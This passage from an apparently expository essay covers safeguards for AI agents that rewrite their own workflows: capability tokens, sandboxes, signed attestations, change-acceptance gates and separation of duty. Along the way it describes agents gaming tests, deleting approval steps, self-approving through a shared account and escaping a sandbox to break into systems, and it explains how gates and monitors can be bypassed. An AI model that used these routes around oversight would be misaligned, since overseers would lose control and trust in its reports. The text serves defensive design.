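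Someone also has to turn plain-language requirements into formal rules, and a monitor will enforce a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a benchmark in which models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language. With GPT-4o, 96.1% of the translations were grammatically valid but only 24.8% had the right meaning, so a rule that runs without errors may still be wrong. A model trained specifically for this translation got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better.

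Rules written by models can also fail to cover some dangers. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots. Of the actions these rules flagged, 95.56% were hazardous, but the rules caught only 70.96% of all hazardous actions. A user who reads the rules may well find each one sensible and not notice what is missing.

The difficulty of writing formal rules depends on how much behavior an organization wants them to cover. A complete description of safe behavior for a household robot is infeasible, but "no deployment of a version without a valid approval of that version" fits on one line. A company with a handful of protected actions can write such rules by hand and test them on short traces.

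## How can permissions and sandboxes keep a check from being skipped?

A monitor in front of the live server protects the approval step only if the agent has no other way to change the website. Agents often have one, because they work with their user's passwords and access rights. An organization can instead withhold the right to deploy from the agent and let only the checkpoint grant it, for one version at a time. A sandbox can block many of the remaining ways around the checkpoint.

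### Programs with all their user's rights

On most computers, a program can do anything that the person who started it can do. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), give the example of Solitaire, which needs little more than its own window but can also read the user's email. They also compare two Unix commands that copy a file. `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives the program two file names, and because a name could refer to any file, the program needs access to all the user's files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the system opens the two files first and hands them to the program, which could do its job with no other access.

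Too much access can do damage even when nobody writes faulty code. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. The compiler could write debugging output to any file the user named. The operators had also given it permission to write to a system directory, because it collected usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing records. When a user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the place for debugging output, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the file.

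Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy, because it acts for two parties and can't indicate which party's permission it is using. Adding rules didn't help much. The conditions for opening a file eventually contained 14 "ands" and "ors", and each change either opened a new security hole or broke a legitimate program.

An agent with its user's rights can become a confused deputy. Suresh and Gao (2026) point out in *AgentCap* that instructions hidden in a document can redirect an agent without defeating any access check, because the agent already has the access. A redesign can cause the same problem without an attacker. If an agent has an engineer's right to deploy and removes the approval step from its workflow, the server accepts the new version as the engineer's own work.

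### Capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable token that names a resource and grants the right to use it in a stated way. Dennis and Van Horn of MIT introduced the word in 1966, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. In their design, each computation has a list of capabilities and can use only what is on the list.

With capabilities, Hardy's compiler would have had one token for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. The user would have had no token for the billing file, and so couldn't have supplied one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, prove that capability systems are fundamentally different from systems that use the usual lists of who may open which file.

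*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) describes the only four ways a program can get a capability, such as the right to deploy. The program can start with it, get it by creating the resource itself, receive it from its creator, or receive it from another program that already holds it. An agent without the right to deploy therefore can't gain it by rewriting its own code, however many times it does so, and can't give it to any program it writes. This holds unless someone who has the right passes it on.

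The holder of a capability can also pass on a weaker version, such as permission to read a file but not to change it. A holder who may want to withdraw access later can give the recipient access only to what Miller calls a caretaker, a small program that forwards requests to the resource. When the holder switches the caretaker off, the recipient still has its capability, but its requests no longer get through.

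These guarantees require new code to start with only the access its creator gives it. Miller warns about "magic names", which the system connects to a resource even though nobody explicitly passed it to the code. A modern example would be a cloud password stored where every program on the machine can read it.

### A token for one release

In the release workflow, the agent would never have a general right to deploy. It would get a token for each approved version:

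1. The agent sends version B to a checkpoint service, which keeps its own copy and computes the digest h.
2. The service has the tests run on that copy and shows the change to the manager.
3. If B passes the tests and the manager approves it, the service signs a token that allows one deployment of h to the live website before a stated time.
4. The agent presents the token and the files to the live server.
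5. The server checks the signature, the time limit and the digest of the files, and confirms that the approval still stands. It marks the token as used and installs the version in a single operation, so that nothing can change in between.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent's capabilities also state any limits on values, such as a maximum payment, and whether the agent may pass the capabilities on.

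The protection rests on four premises:

1. The live server installs a version only if it receives a valid token for that version.
2. Only the checkpoint service can issue such tokens.
3. The service issues a token only after the version has passed its tests and the manager has approved it.
4. There is no other way to change the live website.

If these conditions hold, no unapproved version can go live. Any new live version must have passed the server's check, so it had a valid token. The checkpoint service must have issued that token, and it did so only after the tests and the approval.

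The argument doesn't depend on the agent's workflow, so it covers every workflow the agent might invent, even one written in code that no program can fully analyse. The agent can reorder, merge or delete its other steps without anyone having to verify the new arrangement. But the argument shows only that the check took place, and the manager may still have misunderstood the change.

### Getting the token right

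In practice, approvals often don't match what the agent does. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security problems that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the approval didn't cover the action the agent carried out. In the other five, the approval remained valid after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script.

In AgentCap's example policy for a bank, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once. The token's fields specify the action and the resource but not the full details of the request, so a release system would need to add the digest.

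To prevent repeated use of an approval, the system has to count uses of the approval itself, not just of the token. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) notes that a system that remembers used tokens will still accept a new token issued for the same approval. If the checkpoint service's first reply gets lost and the agent asks again, for example, the service might sign two tokens for one approved payment. *Agenra* (2026) describes an authorization language in which an attempt uses up the approval even if the tool fails. This is inconvenient if the tool did nothing, but a payment may have gone through before the error appeared.

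The agent must also be unable to issue tokens or produce the approvals behind them. *Approve What, Exactly?* cites a survey in which 15 of 21 production agent systems relied on runtime approval. If approving means replying "yes" in the agent's chat, anyone who can write there can approve, possibly including the agent. *Guarded Commits* (2026) observes that the person who approved a code change used to hold the login that carried it out, which tied the approval to the action. Agent systems separate the two. The log entry "Alice approved" doesn't replace that tie, because it doesn't identify the version she approved.

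A subtler mistake is to treat permission to run a check as proof that the check passed. AgentCap can make one token a condition for another, and its bank policy allows a payment only if the agent already has a token for looking up the balance. That token shows that the agent was allowed to look up the balance, not that it did so or that there was enough money. A "run tests" token in the release workflow would have the same weakness, so the checkpoint service should require a signed statement from the test service that this version passed.

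Finally, the manager may withdraw an approval after the service has issued the token. Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents that fixed bugs and then published the result. When the server checked only that the target hadn't changed, all 12 publications with a withdrawn approval went through. When it also checked the approval at publication, none did. After being refused, the agents in 11 of 12 cases published to a staging site, which their instructions named as a fallback and which they had separate permission to use. The sample is small, but the results, like AgentLTL's, favor refusing the action without ending the run.

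### Closing the other routes

The premise that there is no other route is the hardest to satisfy, because a single exception makes it false. A list of the agent's permissions won't reveal every exception. Miller distinguishes permission, which is what a program can do directly, from authority, which includes what it can cause other programs to do. If Alice has permission to change a file and writes whatever Bob asks her to, Bob has authority over the file without having permission to change it. Similarly, an agent that lacks permission to deploy code but can merge it has authority to deploy if every merge triggers a deployment. One of the severe cases that Transluce found had this arrangement.

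A password that allows changes to the live server may be in an old script, a settings file or an engineer's saved login. Searching for every copy helps, but a new one can appear the next day. Configuring the server to accept changes only from the deployment service is safer, because an engineer's ordinary password then won't work even if the agent finds it. People need a separate login for emergency changes, preferably one that requires a physical key.

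Two harmless permissions can be dangerous together, such as reading customer data and sending messages outside the company. AgentCap analyses a policy before use and lists any such combinations an agent could hold at once. It also finds rules so strict that a legitimate task can't finish. The analysis depends on the policy's description of each tool, so it would miss the risk from a folder synchronizer that someone had labelled harmless.

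**Subagents.** An agent may delegate part of its work to other agents. *CAPMAS* (2026) describes systems that pass the user's original access token to every agent, which gives each one far more access than it needs. A system can instead require that a subagent's capabilities be a subset of those of the agent that delegates to it. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) shows by induction that access then can't grow along a delegation chain of any length. For example, no agent in the chain can deploy if the first one can't.

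CAPMAS enforces this with macaroons, which *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes as credentials whose holders can add restrictions but never remove them. The issuer has a secret key K and computes a first signature s₀ = HMAC(K, id), where HMAC is a function that nobody can feasibly reverse. To add a restriction c₁, such as "read only", the holder computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes on the restriction and s₁, but not s₀. Removing the restriction would require s₀, which the recipient can't recover from s₁. The server knows K, so it can check the macaroon by recomputing the chain of signatures. Each agent can add restrictions to a macaroon before passing it on, without contacting the issuer.

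Checks attached to agents can also disappear when the number of agents changes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* says that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer. If a redesign puts a new agent at the front, the old first agent's input check no longer runs. OpenAI recommends placing a check next to the tool that carries out the action. An approval requirement attached to a tool still applies when a nested agent calls that tool.

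It is hard to show that an agent has no route around a check. Son (2026), in *Governed MCP*, built an experimental operating system that checks agents' actions in its core, where the agent can't alter the check. In an earlier version of the paper, Son claimed that the system covered all 123 routes. In the revised version, Son counted 59 and reported that six of them reach resources without passing the check. If each of 59 routes had an independent 99% chance of being closed correctly, the chance that all were closed would be only 55%. Reducing the number of routes will therefore usually work better than guarding each one.

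### Checking signed evidence at the end

An organization can confirm that the required checks took place without controlling the whole workflow. It can collect attestations, which are signed statements that a given check was done on a given version, and verify them just before deployment. Software companies already do this to detect tampering between the writing of a program and its delivery.

The widely used framework in-toto has the project's owner sign a plan, called a layout. The layout lists the required steps, whose key may sign for each step, and which outputs of one step must match the inputs of another. Whoever performs a step signs a record containing the digests of its input and output files. At the end, a verifier compares the records with the layout.

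For the release workflow, the rule could be that a version may go live only if each required check has a valid statement about that version's digest, signed with a key authorized for that check. The agent can then write documentation before or after the tests, run extra checks or split the editing among several agents. If it changes the code after the tests, the digest changes and the old test statement no longer counts.

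This rule also doesn't set the order of the tests and the approval. If the manager should see the test results before deciding, the approval has to include the digest of the test record. The manager can't sign that digest before the record exists, so the signed approval shows that the tests came first.

A signature is only as trustworthy as the protection of its key. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a standard that grades this protection for the process that builds a program. Its first build level requires a record of the build, and the second requires a hosted build service to sign that record. The third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build steps. An agent that writes its own build steps could forge a record at the first level, so an organization that relies on such records for agents should require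 the third. Even at that level, the record shows how a version was built but doesn't establish that it is safe.

Santos-Grueiro identifies another weakness, which arises when a verifier combines statements about different approvals. For example, the manager might approve version h for use with database version 7. After the database moves to version 8, the manager approves h for that version too but later withdraws the second approval. A verifier that looks separately for an active approval and for evidence about database version 8 will find the first in the old approval and the second in the withdrawn one, even though no active approval covers h with database version 8. To prevent this, each statement must identify its approval, and the verifier must accept only a complete set of statements for one approval.

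A signature also still verifies after someone withdraws the approval. The final check must therefore query the approval service, or get a short-lived reservation from it that guarantees the approval for one deployment. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, the software that does this added less than a millisecond of delay on average.

### CaMeL and capabilities attached to data

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) in 2025 to protect agents from instructions hidden in the material they read. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one language model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a restricted Python program. A second model extracts information from untrusted documents but can't call tools or change the plan. A conventional program, the interpreter, carries out the plan.

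The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike a deployment token, they describe data and don't grant an action. A policy uses the labels to allow or refuse each tool call before it runs. If a malicious document supplies a new recipient for an email, the policy can block the email because the address came from an untrusted source.

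*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the design to multi-agent systems. But separating the two models doesn't stop the planner from writing a plan without an approval step. To keep such a plan from skipping the checkpoint, the deployment tool's policy would have to require an approval whose label shows that it came from the approval service.

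AgentCap also checks where sensitive details, such as the recipient of a payment, came from. Across 949 attacked tasks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from another benchmark, InjecAgent, no attack succeeded when the agent used GPT-5.4. Suresh and Gao ran each test once, and as in the Kairos tests, the attacks came from outside the agent. Like the release token, the guarantee depends on nobody being able to bypass the tool interface.

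AgentCap limits repeated attempts with a trust score. The score starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. After three refusals it is 0.27, low enough for the system to withdraw all the agent's capabilities. This would stop an agent from trying hundreds of variations, but it may be too strict on an agent that makes honest mistakes. The bank policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, and by AgentCap's formula an agent would need about 79 normal actions to get back to that score after one refusal.

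### What goes inside the sandbox

For an agent that can redesign its workflow, a reasonable sandbox layout has four areas:

| Area | Contents | Agent's access |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Product code, notes and proposed workflow changes | Read and write |
| Protected folder | Visible tests, written policy and the active workflow | Read only |
| Checking environment | Hidden tests, grader and a clean copy of the visible tests | None |
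| Control services | Signing keys, deployment login, logs and sandbox settings | Only through fixed requests |

Read-only tests don't stop every trick seen in ImpossibleBench. The agent can still return an object that compares as equal to anything, because its code runs in the same program as the test. The grader should copy the finished work into a fresh environment and run it as a separate program. It should then compare the output as plain text or numbers, so that the agent's code can't redefine what "equal" means.

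Hidden tests make it harder to pass the checks without doing the work. They should supplement the visible tests, since hiding all tests lowered honest performance in ImpossibleBench. Hidden tests become less useful as the search receives more scores from them, because it can favor candidates that happen to pass. An organization can use one hidden set to compare candidates and reserve another for the final decision.

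The sandbox's settings must be stored where the agent can't write, or the agent could give itself more access. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this for its coding agent, Codex. Administrators set requirements that users can't override, including that Codex must run in a sandbox that is read-only or allows writing only to certain folders. A network policy allows known destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Codex keeps its login details in the operating system's secure storage and can export records of tool calls, approvals and network decisions to a separate logging system.

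Some of these settings suit everyday programming better than protected actions. The example configuration makes the user's whole development folder writable, so any tests stored there would need separate protection. Users can also approve a type of action for an entire session, which is convenient for routine commands but too broad for deployments. Some read-only commands can run outside the sandbox without approval, but a command that displays a server's settings may also display a password.

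Sandboxes can fail. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity evaluations, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI has since announced stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models. It has added network controls meant to stop a single compromised program or supporting service from opening a path to the internet or to other internal networks on its own. It is also investing in automated attacks that continuously test these barriers. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of the model's written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they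 can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

One failure shouldn't be enough to get past the deployment token check either. If the signing key is on the computer that runs the sandbox, an agent that escapes may be able to approve its own releases. If the key is on a separate machine that accepts only fixed requests, the agent would also have to break into that machine or the live server. Even when people are watching for alerts, the server still has to refuse any version without a valid token, because an agent can deploy a harmful version in far less than 30 minutes.

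## How should an agent's proposed changes to its workflow be accepted or refused?

A deployment token protects the live website whatever workflow the agent invents, but an admission gate, a procedure outside the agent, is still needed to decide which workflows to keep. The gate should refuse any change that breaks a checkpoint, however much it improves performance, and can use static verification as one of its tests. As the standard of evidence for the remaining changes, researchers have used a proof that the change helps, a better benchmark score, or an improvement that causes no loss on protected cases.

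### Proof of benefit

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The machine starts with ordinary problem-solving software, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial code, what is known about the environment, and a utility function for the machine to maximize. When the search finds a new program and a proof that switching to it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search, the machine switches.

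"Continuing to search" includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, so the proof rules out changes that help now but block a larger gain. The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is useful according to the current one.

This standard is too demanding for practical use. A Gödel machine can't adopt an improvement without first proving it is one, and for a release agent the axioms would have to describe how customers, managers and a language model behave. Requiring a proof also wouldn't protect a checkpoint that has too little weight in the utility function. In the earlier example, deleting the approval step raised the release agent's score, so a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function would delete the step as soon as it could prove that doing so raises the score.

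### A better benchmark score

Practical systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, replace the proof with a benchmark. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) found that an agent's benchmark score only weakly predicts how well its descendants perform. Their system therefore rates an agent by the results of all its descendants. That makes the search more efficient, but the results still come from the benchmark, so a checkpoint that the benchmark doesn't measure remains unprotected.

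Scores are also noisy. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested a rule that accepts any change that scores higher on the same small set of problems. One language model proposed the changes by revising the prompts of agents built on other, small models. When no real improvement was available, the rule still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run. On new problems, 72% to 100% of these changes did not help, and the weakest agent's score fell by 4.9 percentage points.

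A change can also raise the average score while breaking tasks that used to work. If it fixes 12 tasks out of 100 and breaks eight, the score rises by four points. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, measured such losses in agents that edit their own written procedures. In the worst case, accepted edits broke 42.8% of the tasks that the agent could already solve. Their gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and counts wins and losses. It refuses a change with five wins and three losses, because a result at least this good would occur 36% of the time if the change made no difference. Eight wins and no losses would occur only 0.4% of the time. With this gate, the 42.8% loss fell to zero, and final scores were higher in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

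### The Self-Healing Harness

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, make the absence of damage an explicit condition. Their agent can write new rules for itself, but software outside the agent decides which rules persist. The process has four stages:

1. **Detect.** After each turn, the harness scores the agent's work from 0 to 1 on measures such as task completion. It looks for a long stretch without progress or a drop of more than 0.15 from the best score so far. If a closer check confirms a fault, it saves the session for replay.
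2. **Notice.** The harness posts a description of the problem in a workspace outside the conversation.
3. **Heal.** The agent reads the notice, inspects the record and writes a rule, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action".
4. **Validate.** The rule takes effect provisionally. The harness replays up to three sessions that had the same failure and up to two protected cases, which are sessions that scored well on at least one measure.

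To persist, the rule must raise its target measure by at least 0.05 in at least one of the failed sessions. It must also lose less than 0.05 on every measure in every replayed session, regardless of its gains elsewhere.

Tayebati and colleagues ran agents with and without the harness in 16 matched comparisons, using four models on office-type tasks, command-line tasks and simulated customer service. Replay led to the acceptance of 420 proposed rules and the rejection of 383. Of the rejected rules, 172 had not fixed their target, and 211 (55%) had fixed it but damaged something that had worked. About a third of the rules that fixed their target therefore caused detectable damage elsewhere, and a gate that tested only the target would have accepted them.

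These figures are uncertain in both directions. Some of the 211 may have been harmless, because agents behave differently from run to run and the team didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. With only two protected cases, the replays probably also missed damage from some accepted rules.

Where replay was impossible, the harness used a weaker test that checked only whether the failure became less frequent over the next three sessions. Because this test has no protected cases, it can't detect damage. The harness accepted all 70 proposed rules on the command-line tasks, where this was the only test available.

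The average task score was higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but most of the differences were small. Only two were statistically clear. The score rose from 0.701 to 0.723 on the office tasks with GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 0.669 to 0.701 on retail customer service with Claude Sonnet 5. These results don't show that the gate caused the improvement, because the comparison agents wrote no rules at all. Tayebati and colleagues did not test agents whose rules take effect without validation, which would isolate the gate's effect. The harness also raised total cost by 72%, and tasks took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

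The design assumes that the agent doesn't try to defeat the gate. The agent has no tool for editing the evaluator, the gate, the saved cases or the record of accepted rules. But the harness has no defense against an agent that finds another way to make its behavior persist, manipulates the evaluator, or writes a harmful rule that none of the measures detect.

The last of these can happen without any bad intent. Suppose the release agent often stalls while it waits for the manager, and it writes the rule "if no answer comes within ten minutes, continue". On replay, task completion rises and no other measure falls, because none of them records approvals, so the gate would accept the rule. Tayebati and colleagues note that permission signals could be added to the measures, which would close this gap. Even then, the rule would be in force during its trial, so an agent with direct access to the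 server could deploy an unapproved version before the gate accepted or refused the rule. Trials should therefore run in a sandbox without access to protected actions.

### When one safeguard hides the loss of another

Adding a measure of harm doesn't fully solve the problem if several safeguards prevent the same harm. Suppose a security scan and the manager's review would each catch a password before it leaks. If an agent deletes the scan, the manager still catches the password. The workflow is faster and the gate detects no new harm, even though the company has lost its backup check.

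Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, tested ways of accepting or refusing proposed changes with an assistant whose notes contained several people's passwords. Four written rules told it, in different ways, not to use another person's password. The researchers proposed deleting one rule at a time and let various gates decide whether to accept each deletion. A deletion caused new misuse in 1.6% of test runs when the remaining rules were still enough, compared with 42.2% when they weren't.

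One gate required 120 harm tests for each version. None of the six series of changes made under this gate ended with an unsafe assistant, but in five of them one more deletion could have made the assistant unsafe. So and colleagues exposed this risk by running the final versions with a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, which misused passwords in 21% of runs. The effect was small with two stronger models.

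Testing on more tasks can reduce safety if a safeguard lowers the agent's success rate. In a second environment, where one safeguard reduced the agent's successes by 15%, a gate that compared versions on 20 tasks kept all six series safe. With 40 tasks, the gate detected that deleting the safeguard raised the success rate, and all six series became unsafe.

A better check is to remove each safeguard in turn and confirm that the others still prevent the harm. When a gate did this check, no series became unsafe, and the final versions misused passwords in 4% of runs with the weaker model. Before accepting a workflow without the scan, the company would have to show that the tests alone and the manager alone would each stop known bad versions. Because the researchers planted most of the deletions, the study shows how gates respond to such proposals but not how often agents make them.

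### Two hundred attempts

Any gate that relies on samples sometimes accepts a bad change. Suppose it has a 1% chance of accepting each bad proposal, independently of the others. After 200 bad proposals, the chance that it has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. An automated search can make 200 proposals quickly, so an error rate that seems low for one decision gives little protection over a whole run.

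*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets one error budget for all tests of proposed changes. With a total budget δ, the k-th test may have an error rate of at most δ/(k(k + 1)), so the rates never total more than δ, however many tests follow. For a budget of 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the tenth 0.045% and the 200th about 0.0001%. Failed and interrupted attempts count too, and restarting the system must not reset the counter.

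The drawback is that the gate refuses more good changes. In one of the team's calculations, a test limited to 512 observations would accept a modest real improvement 28.7% of the time at an error rate of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter rate for the tenth attempt. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), which builds on this method, warns that such a gate may keep refusing changes indefinitely. ZayxShawn prefers to control the error of each decision separately, because a stricter correction across the run sometimes missed the one real improvement.

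The better approach depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A useless prompt edit does little harm and can be replaced later, so a limit on each decision may be enough. But a single accepted change that removes an approval step can expose every later release. The decision on such a change shouldn't depend on a statistical test, because an exact rule can refuse it every time.

The 87% figure also holds only if errors are independent. If the gate has a blind spot, a proposal that exploits it will pass every time, and an agent that sees why its proposals failed can find the blind spot faster. The gate should therefore keep a record of refused changes and send repeated attempts at the same deletion to a person.

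### Ten small losses

A gate that allows small losses can also let quality decline step by step. Suppose it accepts any change that lowers the score by no more than 0.05 from the current version. Ten changes that each lower the score by 0.04 would all pass, and together they could reduce it from 0.90 to 0.50. If the gate compared each version with the original, it would refuse the second change, because the total loss would already be 0.08.

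A workflow can get steadily worse through a series of changes that are each only slightly worse than the version before. Drug regulators call this "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated updates to medical software and found that bio-creep regularly occurred under simple approval policies. Comparing each change only with the original isn't sufficient either. If good changes have raised a score from 0.70 to 0.90, a bad one could lower it to 0.66 and still pass a gate that allows a small loss from the original. A gate should compare a new version with both the original and the best version so far, and limit the total loss from each.

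The Self-Healing Harness avoids part of this problem because it compares each replayed session's score with the score that session had when the harness saved it. A session saved early is therefore held to its early score, but one saved after eight small losses is held only to a lower score.

Accepted rules that are harmless individually can also do harm together. On the office tasks with GPT-5.6 Luna, the harness was 0.017 ahead of the ordinary agent at the start and 0.016 behind it at the end, while the active rules grew from 13 to 70. Every rule that persisted had passed the gate. The harness also has a test that replays all saved cases under all active rules, but it checks for a drop of 0.05 in a single case and couldn't detect a smaller decline spread over many tasks. The harness clearly declined this way in only one of the five configurations with detailed data. Still, an organization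 should occasionally run the original and current workflows side by side on fresh tasks. The tasks need to be fresh because conditions change. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that earlier methods for controlling bio-creep assume that the data stay the same over time.

### Who may change the checkpoints?

The simplest rule is to freeze the checkpoints, so that nobody can approve a change to them. A program can compare a frozen checkpoint with its stored digest without using statistics, and the agent can't improve its chances by trying repeatedly. Freezing need not reduce performance much. When So and colleagues froze the most important safeguard in their second environment and let the agent change everything around it, all six series stayed safe and the task success rate fell by only 5 percentage points. In the same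 environment, the gate that tested the removal of each safeguard lowered the success rate by 35 points.

However, freezing the text of a rule doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. In another of their experiments, an optimizer left all the password rules unchanged but rewrote a nearby template to tell the assistant to log in with the stored passwords. This caused no problems with the original model, but with the weaker model the assistant misused passwords in 5 of 40 runs in the worst case.

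The case for allowing amendments is that checks become obsolete. A test may cover a payment provider that the company no longer uses, and a visible test suite loses value as agents learn to satisfy it. A checkpoint that can't be changed can also block all work. If every release needs approval from one named manager and that manager leaves, nothing can go live, including the change that would name a successor. People would then start using the emergency route for ordinary releases, which leaves the company with less oversight than an orderly amendment would.

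I think the best arrangement has two levels. An automatic gate decides on ordinary changes, while only people can weaken a checkpoint. The agent may report that a check is obsolete and supply evidence, but it can't make the change. The periods below are examples:

| Proposed change | Who decides | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder steps, rewrite prompts, add an extra check | The automatic gate | When it passes |
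| Weaken, replace or remove a checkpoint | Two authorized people | After 7 days |
| Change the gate or these amendment rules | Two authorized people | After 30 days |
| Restore a stricter checkpoint | One authorized person | At once |

During the delay, the old checkpoint stays in force and everyone responsible for it receives a notice, so they have time to object if someone approved the change by mistake, under pressure or through a stolen account. The company can also run the old and new checks side by side to see which versions only the old one refuses. To avoid a deadlock, the amendment procedure must not depend on the checkpoint it is meant to repair.

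The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a similar division for medical software in 2019, as Feng and colleagues describe. A manufacturer would list in advance the kinds of changes it expected to make and the procedure for testing them. Once the agency had approved both, the manufacturer could release changes that passed the procedure without further approval. The proposal did not specify the testing procedure, and small losses can add up over successive changes that each pass it.

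Rolling back a change requires a stored copy of the earlier version that the agent can't alter. The copy has to include more than the workflow file. *Layered Mutability* (2026) warns that restoring the visible part of an agent can leave changes in deeper parts. For example, the company might restore the approval step while the agent's memory still holds a note that approvals are unnecessary for small fixes. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that a rollback reverses only the effects it was designed to cover. It can restore a deleted check but can't recall a payment that went out while the check was missing, so a delay in rolling back matters most for checkpoints on irreversible actions.

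### What must stay outside the agent's reach

If the agent could also propose changes to the gate, and the gate judged them like any others, a single mistake could remove the protection against all later bad changes. The gate that wrongly accepts 1% of bad changes will accept about two of 200 bad proposals on average if the agent cannot change it. If the first bad change it accepts also disables it, every later proposal passes, and the average rises to about 114.

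The trusted base, meaning the parts whose failure would break the guarantee, must therefore stay out of the agent's reach. For the release workflow, it includes the gate's code and thresholds, the protected cases and their original scores, the count of attempts, the list of checkpoints, the signing keys, the logs and the stored earlier versions. Wu and colleagues draw a similar boundary around the evaluator, the test data, the acceptance rule and the error budget. They add that evidence gathered under an old rule can't justify changing that rule.

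Schmidhuber argued the opposite, that the Gödel machine is optimal because it has "no unmodifiable software at all". It can rewrite even its proof searcher. The machine must prove that each rewrite is useful before making it, so rewriting is safe only to the extent that the axioms are true and the utility function is right. The argument doesn't carry over to a gate that relies on samples, because such a gate has no proof. Even the Gödel machine can't rewrite everything, because its hardware protects some parts, such as the clock, from modification.

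*Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that develops its own core, with guards that stop its ordinary writing tools from changing the files that govern it. Because a script may get around guards on individual tools, the trusted base should be on a system where the agent has no write access. In *Ouroboros*, the operator also has a separate channel and an external spending limit, which still work if the agent damages its own code.

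The base can be wrong even if the agent can't change it. While Tayebati and colleagues were developing their harness, the language models that scored the agents wrongly penalized them for using the harness's own read-only tools. This complaint appeared in 14% of the explanations the team sampled, and in 0.17% after people corrected the scoring instructions. An agent able to edit those instructions could have made the same correction, but it could also have made the scoring more lenient.

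## When does an approval show that someone independent decided?

An approval shows an independent decision only if the agent could not have produced it and the approver judged the work. The log entry "approved by the technical lead" is not evidence of either. At one company, agents submitted the only valid approval for more than a quarter of the changes that passed its review rule. Even when people approve requests themselves, they often don't look closely.

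### Separation of duty

Separation of duty is the rule that whoever makes a change may not also approve it. Accountants relied on it long before computers. A clerk who can order goods, confirm their delivery and authorize the payment can pay a fake supplier for goods that never arrived. If each of these tasks goes to a different clerk, all three have to take part in the fraud.

In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney built a model of computer security around this rule. They argued that businesses worry less about secrecy, the main concern of military security, than about fraud and error. In the Clark–Wilson integrity model, people can change important data only through certified programs. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data, and someone has to confirm that the list gives no one conflicting duties. Whoever certifies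 a program or changes its list may not run that program. Otherwise clerks could add themselves to the list of people who may approve payments, approve one, and then remove themselves.

The paper led security specialists to hold a workshop on data integrity that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. In a later reply to Clark and Wilson, Nash and Poland described a dynamic form of separation of duty that businesses use. Under a dynamic rule, an employee may both prepare and approve payments, but never the same payment. Code review usually works this way, since any developer may approve a colleague's change but not their own.

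Such a rule assumes that two accounts represent two people who judge independently. Agents can write a change from one person's account and approve it from another's without either person having read it.

### The approvals at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) documents this problem at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' confidential financial documents. Manji, the technical lead, works with two engineers. By September 2026, Manji was running many sessions of the coding agent Claude Code in parallel. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' changes and submitted approvals, and another merged approved changes. All the sessions used Manji's account on GitHub, which hosts the company's code.

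The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how it protects customers' data. It planned to use its approval records as evidence that a second person had accepted each change. Under its rule, a change could enter the main branch, the shared version of the code, only through a pull request, a proposed change that others can review. Each pull request needed approval from an account other than the author's and had to pass an automated check. The same rule applied to releases to customers.

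Manji later recomputed from GitHub's records whether each merge had met the rule, without assuming that GitHub had enforced it. A merge passed this test if it met two conditions:

1. Another account had approved the exact version merged, before the merge, and that approval was still in force.
2. The latest run of the required check on that version had started and finished before the merge, and had succeeded.

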